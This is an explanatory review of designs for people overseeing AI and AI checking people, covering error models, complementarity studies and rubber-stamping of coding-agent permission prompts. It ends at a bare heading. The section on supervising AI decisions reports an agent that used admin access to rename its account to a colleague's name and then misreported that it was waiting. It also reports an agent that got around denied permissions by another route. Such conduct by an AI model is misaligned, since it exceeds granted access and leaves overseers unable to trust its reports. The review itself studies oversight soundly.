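# AI as supervised tool, adviser or supervisor: designs for overseeing fallible decision-makers

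## Who decides and who checks

Human oversight of AI means that a person monitors an AI system and steps in when its output looks wrong. An AI can also monitor a person's decisions and comment on them or stop them. Both make mistakes, so each can check the other, and hospitals, courts and lenders must decide which checks which. In a *human-in-the-loop* arrangement, the AI produces the decision and a person corrects, approves or stops it. In an *AI-in-the-loop* arrangement, a person runs the decision process and the AI informs, questions or checks that person. Engineers often call both "human-in-the-loop", but Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that several systems with that name should be called AI-in-the-loop.

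Natarajan and colleagues describe a physician whose diabetic patient has injured a knee. She prescribes oral steroids for the pain. An AI system then suggests that she reconsider, because the patient has diabetes (steroids raise blood sugar). She might answer that the pain is acute and that relieving it comes first, or she might say that the patient never told her about the diabetes and change the prescription.

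She can give either answer because the hospital has left her in charge. The hospital could have set up much the same software in ways that divided the power differently.

*The AI decides and she approves.* The software reads the record and issues an order for a different painkiller, which she can approve or stop. The AI is a supervised tool because its outputs take effect only with a person's approval or under their monitoring.

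*The AI recommends and she decides.* The AI recommends the same painkiller on her screen, beside an empty order form. She fills in the form herself and can order steroids instead.

*She decides and the AI comments.* In this, the original case, the AI is an adviser. It may inform, recommend or warn, and she may ignore it without anyone's permission.

*She decides and the AI can block.* She orders steroids, but the AI stops the order before it reaches the pharmacy. The AI now has a supervisory role because it can block, change or escalate her decision without her consent. Toyota's Guardian concept, in which a person drives and the car can intervene, is an example. Its Chauffeur concept is not, because the car does the driving.

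These arrangements differ in who decides first, who has final authority, and what happens by default if the checker does nothing.

| Arrangement | Decides first | Final authority | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides, physician approves | AI | Physician | The AI's order goes out when her time to object runs out; if her signature is compulsory, no order goes out |
| AI recommends, physician decides | AI | Physician | No order goes out |
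| Physician decides, AI comments | Physician | Physician | Her order goes out |
| Physician decides, AI can block | Physician | AI | Her order goes out |

In the top two rows, the AI goes first and the physician has the last word, so the rows can differ only in the default, which is what happens if she doesn't respond. Suppose she walks away from the screen. If the AI was recommending a drug, the patient gets nothing until she comes back. If the AI had decided on the drug and given her ten minutes to object, the patient gets it when the time runs out. The bottom two rows have the same default and differ only in who has authority, which nobody will notice until the physician and the software disagree.

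### Gates and switches

"Approve" covers two designs, as the table's first row shows. At one level of the scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At the next level, it does so unless the person vetoes in time. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, object that the scale treats this step as just another increase in machine authority, when it changes the kind of causal role the person has.

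Baum and Laux define the two roles by cause and effect. A person is *in the loop* if and only if the process cannot effectively generate any output without that person's contribution. They call this a gate, and a physician whose signature is compulsory is one. A person is *on the loop* if the process generates an output by default and the person can intervene from outside to prevent, modify or override it. They call this a switch, which describes a physician with ten minutes to object.

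If a person must sign every decision, "AI decides, she approves" is very close to "AI recommends, she decides", because nothing happens without her in either case. The remaining difference is that in the first design the software has already filled in the form.

A gate requires a person to approve each order, but that person may click "approve" every time without judging any of the orders. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for a person who is prepared and positioned to monitor the process and intervene to substantially reduce the risks. On their account, a well-prepared person with a switch, who can intervene but whose approval isn't required, can protect people better than someone who approves orders perfunctorily at a gate. A signature alone may also fail to meet legal duties of human oversight.

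Baum and Laux use "human in the loop" differently from Natarajan and colleagues. For Baum and Laux, a judge who reads a computer's risk score before passing sentence is a human in the loop, since there is no sentence without a judge. By Natarajan and colleagues' test, the same case is AI-in-the-loop, since the judge runs the process and the score only informs it. Both descriptions are accurate, because Baum and Laux classify by what the output needs in order to exist, while Natarajan and colleagues classify by who is in charge. The terms "gate" and "switch" express the causal point without this ambiguity.

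Baum and Laux define the roles for people overseeing AI, but the test works just as well when an AI oversees people. An AI that can block prescriptions is a switch if orders go through unless it intervenes. It is a gate if the pharmacy fills no order without its clearance, in which case a server failure stops every prescription in the building.

Where one draws the boundary of "the process" also matters. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change (the driver is a gate) and reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects (a switch). The same car brakes in emergencies too fast for anyone to intervene, but a driver who can adjust the braking thresholds beforehand still has some corrective influence. Other switches act late. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three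 months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's logged conversations with 159 students. Because the students had already read the answers under review, a tutor's correction could at best shape future ones.

Baum and Laux separately ask about independence, meaning whether the person could have reached the same judgement by other means. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality overlay could not. After long enough, an intensive-care clinician could not either, if her sense of which patients are in danger has come from the alarm system she oversees. She can still overrule the system, but she is a weaker check on it because she judges it with ideas she partly took from it.

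### The algorithm in the loop

The idea of reversing the human-in-the-loop arrangement is older than the phrase "AI-in-the-loop". *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) proposed "algorithm-in-the-loop" for settings such as pretrial release, where a risk score informs a judge's decision on whether to free a defendant until trial. Earlier authors had used the term in another sense in simulation and modelling. Green and Chen describe human-in-the-loop computing as using people to cover the blind spots of algorithms, for instance by labelling photographs. Algorithm-in-the-loop systems instead use computation to cover people's cognitive blind spots, such as the difficulty of finding patterns in large datasets. The algorithm's accuracy then matters only through its effect on the quality of the person's decision.

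In an experiment accompanying the proposal, they trained a risk model on records of American defendants and asked 554 online workers to estimate how likely particular defendants were to miss their trial or be arrested before it. Only some of the workers saw the model's estimate. The model was not especially accurate, though it was comparable to the tools that courts use. Even so, the workers who saw its estimate predicted less accurately than the model did alone.

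In a follow-up the same year, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen varied how people received the figure. In this study, 1,156 workers judged defendants and 732 judged loan applicants. Green and Chen scored each prediction as 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the prediction is a probability and the outcome is 0 or 1. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction of 50% always scores 0.75.

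Two of their comparisons match two of the sorting questions. To vary the default, they showed one group the model's figure beside an empty answer scale and gave another group a scale with the model's figure already selected. Accuracy did not differ significantly. To vary who decides first, they had a further group answer alone, then see the figure and answer again. That group did best:

| Condition | Pretrial score | Loans score |
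|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Person sees the model's figure | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Person answers, sees the figure, answers again | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Answering first produced a small but statistically significant gain in both settings. Some of the gain came from practice. Even before seeing the model's figure for a case, this group gave better answers than people who never saw the model.

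Defaults may still matter outside this experiment. Every worker had to submit an answer, so the experiment could test the effect of a pre-filled form but not what happens when the checker doesn't respond. The workers were also laypeople who were paid a bonus for accuracy. Real defaults can be stronger than a preselected answer. Green and Chen note that some courts treat the model's prediction as the presumptive answer and require a judge to justify overriding it. The experiment also didn't vary who had authority, since the person always made the final decision.

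### Control, bias and evaluation

Natarajan and colleagues draw much the same distinction as Green and Chen, but explain more of its implications for designers. They separate the two kinds of system by who has control, where bias comes from and how the system is evaluated.

Their example of human-in-the-loop control is a video recommender. A user can correct an unsuitable recommendation or deliberately feed the system bad content, and the software uses that input but picks the next video itself. An AI-in-the-loop system is added to a process that people already run, so if the hospital removes the software, the physician still treats the patient's knee.

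Bias enters the recommender through historical data and through knowledge that people build in. An adversary can exploit the second route, so Natarajan and colleagues want such systems to model how credible each human adviser is. The physician's assistant also has data and model biases, and the physician can add her own when she reads its output, because she will more readily trust a suggestion that fits what she already expected. Natarajan and colleagues therefore emphasize explanation and transparency for this kind of system.

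They accept the usual accuracy measures for evaluating a system that decides. For a system that assists, they want to know how it affected the decision and the patient. They consider ablation studies, which remove a component to see what changes, useful for systems that decide and essential for systems that assist.

An invented example illustrates the usual measures and why they fall short. Suppose physicians write 1,000 prescriptions, of which 50 are mistakes. An AI warns about 40 of the mistakes and 95 of the 950 correct prescriptions. Each of those 95 warnings is a *false positive*, a report of a problem that isn't there. When the system is checking somebody's decision, a false positive is called a *false alert*. The 10 mistakes that drew no warning are *false negatives*. *Sensitivity*, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of real problems that the system catches, here 40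 out of 50, or 80%. But only 40 of the 135 warnings, about 30%, are correct.

Suppose two hospitals install this software under different arrangements, and its sensitivity is 80% in both. If it only comments, the physician spends a moment reading each false alert. If it blocks prescriptions, 95 patients wait for drugs they should have had.

The 10 missed mistakes raise the problem of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. Green and Chen describe two forms, and testing the software alone will detect neither. In an omission error, people fail to notice that the system has erred, such as when the physician assumes her order is safe because no warning appeared. In a commission error, people follow the system without considering evidence against it, such as when she cancels a sound prescription because of a false alert.

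Natarajan and colleagues assign the two kinds of system to tasks rather than to whole professions. They think the two are usually nested within a domain, with well-defined tasks that can be automated inside broader, ill-defined ones that need a person. Spotting drug interactions, for example, is well understood, while general diagnosis is not. They would likewise automate route planning but leave driving in dense city traffic to a person with assistance, and automate much of the grading of assignments but let teachers revise the curriculum. The steroid case fits this pattern because the narrow check on drug and disease is part of a treatment decision that belongs to the physician.

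This position paper, which its authors call a "blue sky paper", reports no experiments. They sort tasks by their own judgement, and some of their choices look debatable, such as assigning early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease to automation. They offer no measure of how well-defined a task has to be before a machine should run it.

### Whose errors come first

The competing vocabularies reflect a dispute about which party needs help. One side starts from the errors of AI. Kashima, Oyama and colleagues (2022) survey systems that enlist people to solve problems computers cannot. In *Trustworthy Human Computation*, they argue that AI decisions always contain errors, so human judgement is necessary at important points wherever lives are at stake, as in automated driving and medical diagnosis. Faas and colleagues make a similar case for the tutors, arguing that a learning assistant may hallucinate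 or teach badly and that somebody owes the students a duty of care.

The opposing argument starts from human error. A physician may forget to ask about diabetes, or a patient may forget to mention it, but a machine that reads the record does not depend on either of them remembering. The cognitive blind spots that Green and Chen describe are part of this argument.

Both premises are true, but a designer must still choose a default and a final authority. It then matters whether the party with final authority can tell when the other is wrong. Green and Chen found that, however they presented the model's figure, participants could not reliably judge its accuracy or their own, and in some conditions the more confident participants did worse. This weakens the hope that a person with final authority will catch the machine's mistakes. It also weakens the case for using the machine as an adviser,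 because advice only helps people who know when to take it.

Green and Chen argue against letting the model decide alone, even though it outscored everyone who consulted it. They cite due process and algorithms' poor reasoning about novel or marginal cases, where a court would most want a person's attention. Their experiments can't settle whether people actually correct the algorithm's mistakes in such cases. The experiments also didn't test the remaining option, a machine with the power to stop a person. Its value would depend on how often the machine is wrong when the person is right.

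## How the errors of a person and an AI combine

A checker helps by catching wrong decisions and does harm by changing right ones. A simple model shows how the two effects add up. In it, a hospital must decide whether a drug is safe for each patient. Every answer is either right or wrong, and every mistake counts the same.

Let the AI answer first, under a physician's supervision. The AI is wrong in a share *a* of cases. The physician corrects a share *d* of its errors, and she spoils a share *f* of its correct answers by changing them. The final error rate is

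error = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)f

Now let the physician answer first, with an AI checking her. She is wrong in a share *h* of cases. The AI flags a share *s* of her errors, and she heeds a share *c* of those true alerts. It also raises false alerts on a share *q* of her correct answers, and she wrongly obeys a share *w* of them. The error rate is

error = h(1 − sc) + (1 − h)qw

Each formula adds the mistakes nobody fixed to the mistakes the check created. If the AI can overrule her, every alert takes effect, so *c* and *w* both equal 1.

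### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The supervised AI is wrong 10% of the time. The physician corrects 30% of its errors and makes 2% of its correct answers wrong. Working alone, she is wrong 15% of the time. The checking AI flags 80% of her errors. She follows 60% of those alerts and 20% of false ones. The table shows the results when the checking AI raises false alerts on 5% and on 10% of her correct answers.

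| Arrangement | Mistakes left standing | Right answers spoiled | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician supervises AI | 7.0% | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| AI advises physician, q = 0.05 | 7.8% | 0.85% | 8.65% |
| AI overrules physician, q = 0.05 | 3.0% | 4.25% | 7.25% |
| AI advises physician, q = 0.10 | 7.8% | 1.7% | 9.5% |
| AI overrules physician, q = 0.10 | 3.0% | 8.5% | 11.5% |

At the lower false-alert rate, the AI that overrules the physician does best. A physician who is free to ignore alerts ignores 40% of the true ones, which leaves more errors than she prevents by resisting false ones. At the higher rate, leaving the decision to her works better than overruling her, because there are twice as many false alerts and she resists 80% of them. The two arrangements perform equally well when *q* is near 0.071, or about seven false alerts for every hundred correct decisions.

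Correct answers greatly outnumber mistakes here, so a low rate of spoiling can undo a high rate of correction. The supervising physician corrects 30% of the AI's errors, but she would cancel the benefit by spoiling 3.3% of its correct answers. The person's skill matters for the same reason. Suppose a better physician is wrong only 5% of the time, and the checking AI has the lower false-alert rate. The AI would cut her error rate to 3.55% as an adviser, but raise it to 5.75% if it could overrule her. A hospital that tests a checking AI on trainees could therefore increase its specialists' error rate by letting the AI overrule them.

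The table's comparison between supervision and overruling is not quite fair. In a yes-or-no task, an AI that reverses every answer it disagrees with is in effect deciding every case. If its alerts mark the cases where its own answer differs, then 7.25% is also the error rate it would have alone, compared with 10% for the supervised AI. For the two to be equally accurate, with 80% of her errors still flagged, *q* has to be about 0.082. The error rate is then 10% with overruling and 9.2% with advice, while supervision stays at 8.8%.

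The model also holds some rates fixed that would probably change in practice. A physician who sees many false alerts may start ignoring the true ones, so *c* could fall as *q* rises. When a task has more than two possible answers, blocking a wrong answer also doesn't identify the right one.

### Shared errors

Neither design is likely to catch a mistake that both parties would make. A physician supervising an AI approves its wrong answer if she would have given the same one, and an AI checking her work raises no alert if it would have made the same error.

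In the example, the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and the physician in 15%. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 1.5% of cases. If the AI errs only where she does, both are wrong in 10%. A judge who settled every disagreement correctly, but could choose only between their two answers, would reduce the error rate to 1.5% in the first situation and do no better than the AI alone in the second.

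The formulas account for this overlap through *d* and *s*, the shares of errors caught. These shares depend on whose errors are being checked as well as on the checker. An AI that catches 80% of one group's mistakes may catch a far smaller share in a group whose mistakes resemble its own. The overlap may also grow over time, as with the intensive-care clinician who learned what counts as dangerous from the alarm system she oversees.

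In practice, the errors of people and AIs overlap. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives counts from seven studies in which clinicians diagnosed cases, saw an AI's answer and then decided again. In one study, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of bowel lesions. Before seeing the AI's answers they were wrong 23% of the time, and the AI was wrong 27% of the time. If these errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong in about 6.3% of judgements, but both were wrong in 13.0%. In their final answers, the endoscopists corrected 245 of these 1,371 shared mistakes, but they also switched away from 173 answers that they and the AI had both got right.

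A person and an AI will probably share some errors, since a blurred image or an unusual disease is hard for everyone. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five large language models on 2,133 written cases. Physicians listed the correct diagnosis in about 51% of all cases, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases that a given model had missed. They were still right in about a third of the cases a model missed, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician.

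A machine may nevertheless be a more independent check on a person than another person. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people and five image classifiers label 4,800 distorted photographs. They estimated that confidence across images had a correlation of about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines, but only about 0.4 between a person and a machine. Zöller and colleagues found a similar pattern in diagnosis. The language models' diagnoses agreed with one another more than with physicians' diagnoses, especially when both diagnoses were wrong, so a second model would be a poor substitute for the physician. Both studies used systems that are now old, and the errors of newer ones may overlap with people's to a different degree.

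### When a pair beats both its members

A person and an AI achieve *complementarity*, which many researchers call synergy, when they do better together than either does alone. This is a harder test than improving on the unaided person. As Steyvers and Kumar explain in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a person can improve just by copying a more accurate AI, but then it's unclear why anyone needs her in the decision, legal and ethical reasons aside.

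Low overlap makes complementarity easier, but it isn't enough. Steyvers and colleagues used a statistical model to combine labels and confidence ratings, and asked when a person and a machine would beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines. The person and the machine had to be about equally accurate. Lower correlation between them allowed a larger gap in accuracy, but even with no correlation the gap had a limit, because a much weaker partner has too little to add.

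Campagner and colleagues derive a condition for complementarity that doesn't depend on how the person and the AI reach their answers. They assume that the final decision never departs from an answer on which both agree. The pair is then complementary if and only if, when the two disagree, the one whose answer is adopted is right more often than wrong. This must hold separately for cases where the person's answer is adopted, which they call *human correction*, and cases where the AI's is, which they call *algorithmic correction*. If the AI is more accurate overall, human correction alone determines whether the pair is complementary.

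In the worked example, human correction holds once *q* passes 0.071, which is also where advice starts to outperform overruling. Below that point, the physician's refusals do more harm than good. Her error rate with advice is 8.65%, compared with 7.25% for the software alone. When *q* is 0.10, the pair is complementary, with an error rate of 9.5% against 11.5% for the software and 15% for her. Yet patients suffer more mistakes than before, because the software has become worse. A hospital shouldn't choose software by complementarity alone, because it compares a pair only with its own members.

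Campagner and colleagues found complementarity in three of their seven studies. In the other four, the AI was stronger and human correction failed. They call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

Their counts fit a different explanation better. In those four studies combined, clinicians who were initially right kept their answer against wrong advice 86% of the time, but those who were initially wrong also rejected correct advice 66% of the time. Because the AI was usually right when they disagreed, resisting its advice caused more errors than it prevented. All four studies used simulated AI systems, whose mistakes may not resemble those of real software.

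### No free lunch

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that, under broad assumptions, a hospital cannot guarantee good results with a fixed rule, such as following whichever party is more confident. In the proof, each party gives a probability, and these probabilities are *calibrated*: of all the cases to which a party gives a 70% chance of "yes", 70% turn out to be "yes". A rule turns the parties' probabilities into a single yes or no, and always gives the same answer for the same probabilities.

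Peng and colleagues call a rule *reliable* if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate party in every possible setting. This is a much weaker requirement than complementarity, yet they prove that every reliable rule follows the same party essentially all the time. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the more confident party are each less accurate than every party alone in some settings.

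Calibration describes a party's record over all its cases, but the rule depends on its record in the cases where the other party disagrees. Suppose a physician is 95% sure of each of 100 answers and is right about 95 of them. If the AI disagrees with her only on the five she got wrong, she is wrong every time they disagree, despite being 95% sure. With a different AI, she might be right every time they disagree. The hospital can't tell which situation it is in from the two parties' probabilities alone.

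In their proof, Peng and colleagues find, for each party, probabilities at which the rule's answer differs from that party's. They construct cases in which differing is a mistake, then combine the cases into one setting where the rule is less accurate than every party.

The one exception is when a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. That party is then always right, whatever the other believes, so it is safe to follow. One party could therefore make the decisions while the other overrides only mistakes so obvious that it is certain of them, since being 95% sure would not be enough. The overruling AI in the worked example doesn't meet this standard at either false-alert rate.

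The theorem is about guarantees across all settings, so it doesn't show that simple rules usually fail. Peng and colleagues also identify two conditions that let other methods succeed. The first is that errors are independent. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes this when it shows that a majority vote is more accurate than any single voter, provided each voter is right more often than wrong. Nobody can ensure that a person's errors and an AI's are independent. The second condition is having data on how both perform on the same cases, which designers can also use to decide which cases go to the person and which to the AI. Zöller and colleagues used part of such data to set how much weight to give physicians and each language model, then tested the weights on the rest. Pooling one physician's diagnoses with one model's gave better results than either alone.

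### What the experiments found

That success came from combining by formula. In most experiments a person does the combining, and the results are worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, each expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

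People with AI did better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.64. But they did worse than the better of the two parties:

| Experiments | Person with AI, compared with the better party alone (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 |
| Person stronger than AI | +0.46 |
| AI stronger than person | −0.54 |

In decision tasks, participants chose among fixed options, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as text. The average gain for creation tasks, based on only 34 effect sizes, was not significantly different from zero, but it did differ significantly from the average for decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work has routine parts that an AI can take over, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

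Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative strength with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. People classified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. This agrees with Campagner and colleagues' result that a pair with a stronger AI needs human correction. But people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, so the figures provide little evidence about an AI that overrules people.

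The average loss also depended on the period. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing advanced AI, points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall loss or gain among the studies from 2022 and 2023. One might have expected a gain from newer systems.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53. They again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, with an effect size of −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments. Fewer than a tenth of the effect sizes could be used for this second comparison, because most studies never measured the AI alone.

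The 2026 analysis found that when a person and an AI divided the task, for instance by handling different sub-tasks, the pair did better relative to the stronger of the two working alone. The earlier analysis had found only three experiments with sub-tasks assigned in advance, too few to tell whether this helped. The new association is exploratory and could reflect other features of the studies.

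AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for *AutoAnalysis*. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI system checked similar samples. The analysis also excludes work that has not passed peer review, so it tends to leave out tests of the newest models.

### Whether the laboratory is unfair to people

These experiments may give people too little chance to learn when the AI is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback on which answers were right.

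Compared with the better party, the combination averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Explanations may help only if people can find out whether to believe them. But no study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so something else about the studies that offered it could explain the difference.

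Another objection is that laboratory tasks leave out information that experts have and the AI lacks. A physician on a ward can examine the patient, watch him walk and remember his last visit. In the study by Zöller and colleagues, physicians and language models read the same text. If the extra information lets physicians avoid mistakes that the AI makes, the two will share fewer errors on the ward, and such a study will underestimate what they could do together.

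Vaccaro and colleagues accept that the tasks and participants in their 2024 analysis may not represent practical use. Their 2026 analysis gives this concern some indirect support, since online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. However, those gains were measured against the person working alone, and the 2024 analysis found no significant effect of participant type on complementarity.

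Experts working with AI have not reliably outperformed the better of the two alone, either. Campagner and colleagues' seven studies involved only medical professionals, and four showed no complementarity. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomized trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it.

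These results show that expertise is not sufficient, but they don't resolve the objection, because the experts worked on prepared cases without the knowledge they would have of their own patients. The 2024 analysis doesn't resolve it either, because Vaccaro and colleagues did not code whether participants knew anything that the AI did not. A direct test would give some physicians information withheld from the AI, then measure whether they and the AI shared fewer errors and whether the physicians' overrides became more accurate.

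Having information the AI lacks can help a physician, as when she overrides its advice because of a symptom it has no record of. But it can also give her an excuse to reject good advice, which the clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' four unsuccessful studies already did too often.

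## People supervising an AI's decisions

The worked example assumed that a physician supervising an AI corrects 30% of its errors. To correct an error, she has to notice that something is wrong, judge how much harm it could do, decide to step in, and act before the harm happens. Because she has to succeed at all four steps, an 80% success rate at each would mean she corrects only 41% of the errors.

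An AI *agent*, which uses software tools to carry out a task in many stages, can make every step of supervision difficult. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent had an administrator's login to the company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

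Anyone overseeing this agent would have had to notice the renaming of the administrator account in a log of 201 events. To judge the harm, they would have needed to know something about what the account was for. Stopping the run would have meant giving up on a task that seemed to need only a reply, and the account would still have had its new name.

Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median error occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap between the error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. An overseer who waits for a visible symptom will therefore usually discover the error long after it was made. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A person reading the log might have acted. But these figures depend on an AI's reading of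 the logs. And because every run had failed, they can't show how often similar evidence would raise a false alarm in a successful run.

How much an overseer must do depends on the purpose of the oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three increasingly demanding standards. Handover requires the overseer to take control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection also requires her to find bad outputs from a system that appears to be working. Synergy, or complementarity, requires her to do this while leaving good outputs alone.

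### Before, during and after

A hospital can have a physician approve every order its AI writes, watch orders as they go out, or review some of them later. Approving every order takes some of her attention each time. If she watches orders as they go out, she has to catch a mistake while she can still stop it. Later review can wait until she is free, but it comes too late to prevent mistakes in the orders she reviews.

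Later review, however, can uncover faults that no single case would reveal. A radiologist can correct one AI-written report, as Gaube and colleagues point out, while a system designer who follows many reports may notice that the model's accuracy is drifting and retrain it. The designer may also notice unfairness between groups of patients.

A small sample is often enough to find a repeated fault. Suppose the physician reviews a random 5% of orders and recognizes every mistake she sees. She has about a 95% chance of catching a fault at least once if it affects 60 orders, but only a 5% chance if it affects a single order. Random sampling suits a system whose worst faults recur and do little harm each time. It would probably miss a rare, disastrous mistake, so the hospital might instead choose orders for review by how much harm a mistake would do.

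Software developers already combine several kinds of oversight. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who used coding agents at work. Much of the developers' oversight came before the agent acted. Some listed things the agent must never delete. They drafted plans with the agent and broke large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately.

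Developers rarely watched the agent work, perhaps because each piece of work was small and finished quickly. When they noticed an agent going wrong, correcting it midway was unreliable, and one developer would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. They talked most about reviewing the finished code. Approval rates don't measure all the work this took, because developers felt they had to review everything again after asking for a fix, in case the agent had changed other parts too.

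Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews date from mid-2025, when agents handled smaller tasks. People may since have moved towards live monitoring as they gained experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, in Anthropic's data on its coding agent Claude Code, experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more often during complex tasks. Interruptions show that users were paying attention, but not whether they stepped in at the right moment.

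### What an overseer needs

Faas and colleagues, who followed the university tutors, draw on earlier work to name four things that oversight depends on, each of which can fail on its own: what overseers can know about the system, what they can change, whether they can stay focused on the task, and what motivates them.

Overseers cannot rely on their own knowledge to check work that goes beyond what they understand. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another said that developers usually have to trust the model when working with an unfamiliar code library.

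An overseer can lack power even with a button marked "deny". In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, an interviewee refused several of an agent's requests. The agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the boundary. The tutors had even less power. Their lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback before letting it affect students, so the feedback changed the assistant only once during the study. An overseer with this little power may still be blamed for the outcome.

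The person overseeing an AI agent has limited attention for oversight because they are usually also its user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that this person must pursue a goal while judging the safety of each step and keeping track of a fast-moving plan. They also see a conflict of interest, since the person who approves an action often benefits when the agent finishes sooner.

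Motivation depends partly on whether the work seems to matter. The tutors had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week, and they disliked repeating the task and never seeing what their corrections achieved. A highly accurate system can reduce motivation further because it leaves people little to correct.

### Rubber-stamping

A person who has lost any of these can keep approving decisions, and the process will look the same from outside. This is *rubber-stamping*, and approval rates suggest that it is common. For a long time, Claude Code asked users for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%.

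A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of the requests are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve 97% of them. Claude Code users also rejected 39% of the plans they saw, so the same people do sometimes refuse an agent. They may read plans more closely than requests, or plans may just need changing more often.

Researchers can tell whether people approve requests carefully or out of habit only by asking them to approve something that nobody should. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

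Anthropic ran an automated check on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers blocked only six that the check allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have blocked 943 commands, about half a percentage point more than the check alone.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing the prompts with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no files of their own to lose. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, the testers stopped only 13.6% of these commands, and they would have had to stop several times as many when protecting their own work to come near the software's rate.

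Many users turn off the prompts that ask them to approve an agent's actions. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompts gave them too little information to judge. Users may accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

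Repeated approval is poor evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. If an agent uses past approvals to learn when to stop asking for permission, it may stop asking about actions that people approved only because they were too tired to read the requests.

### Active but ineffective checking

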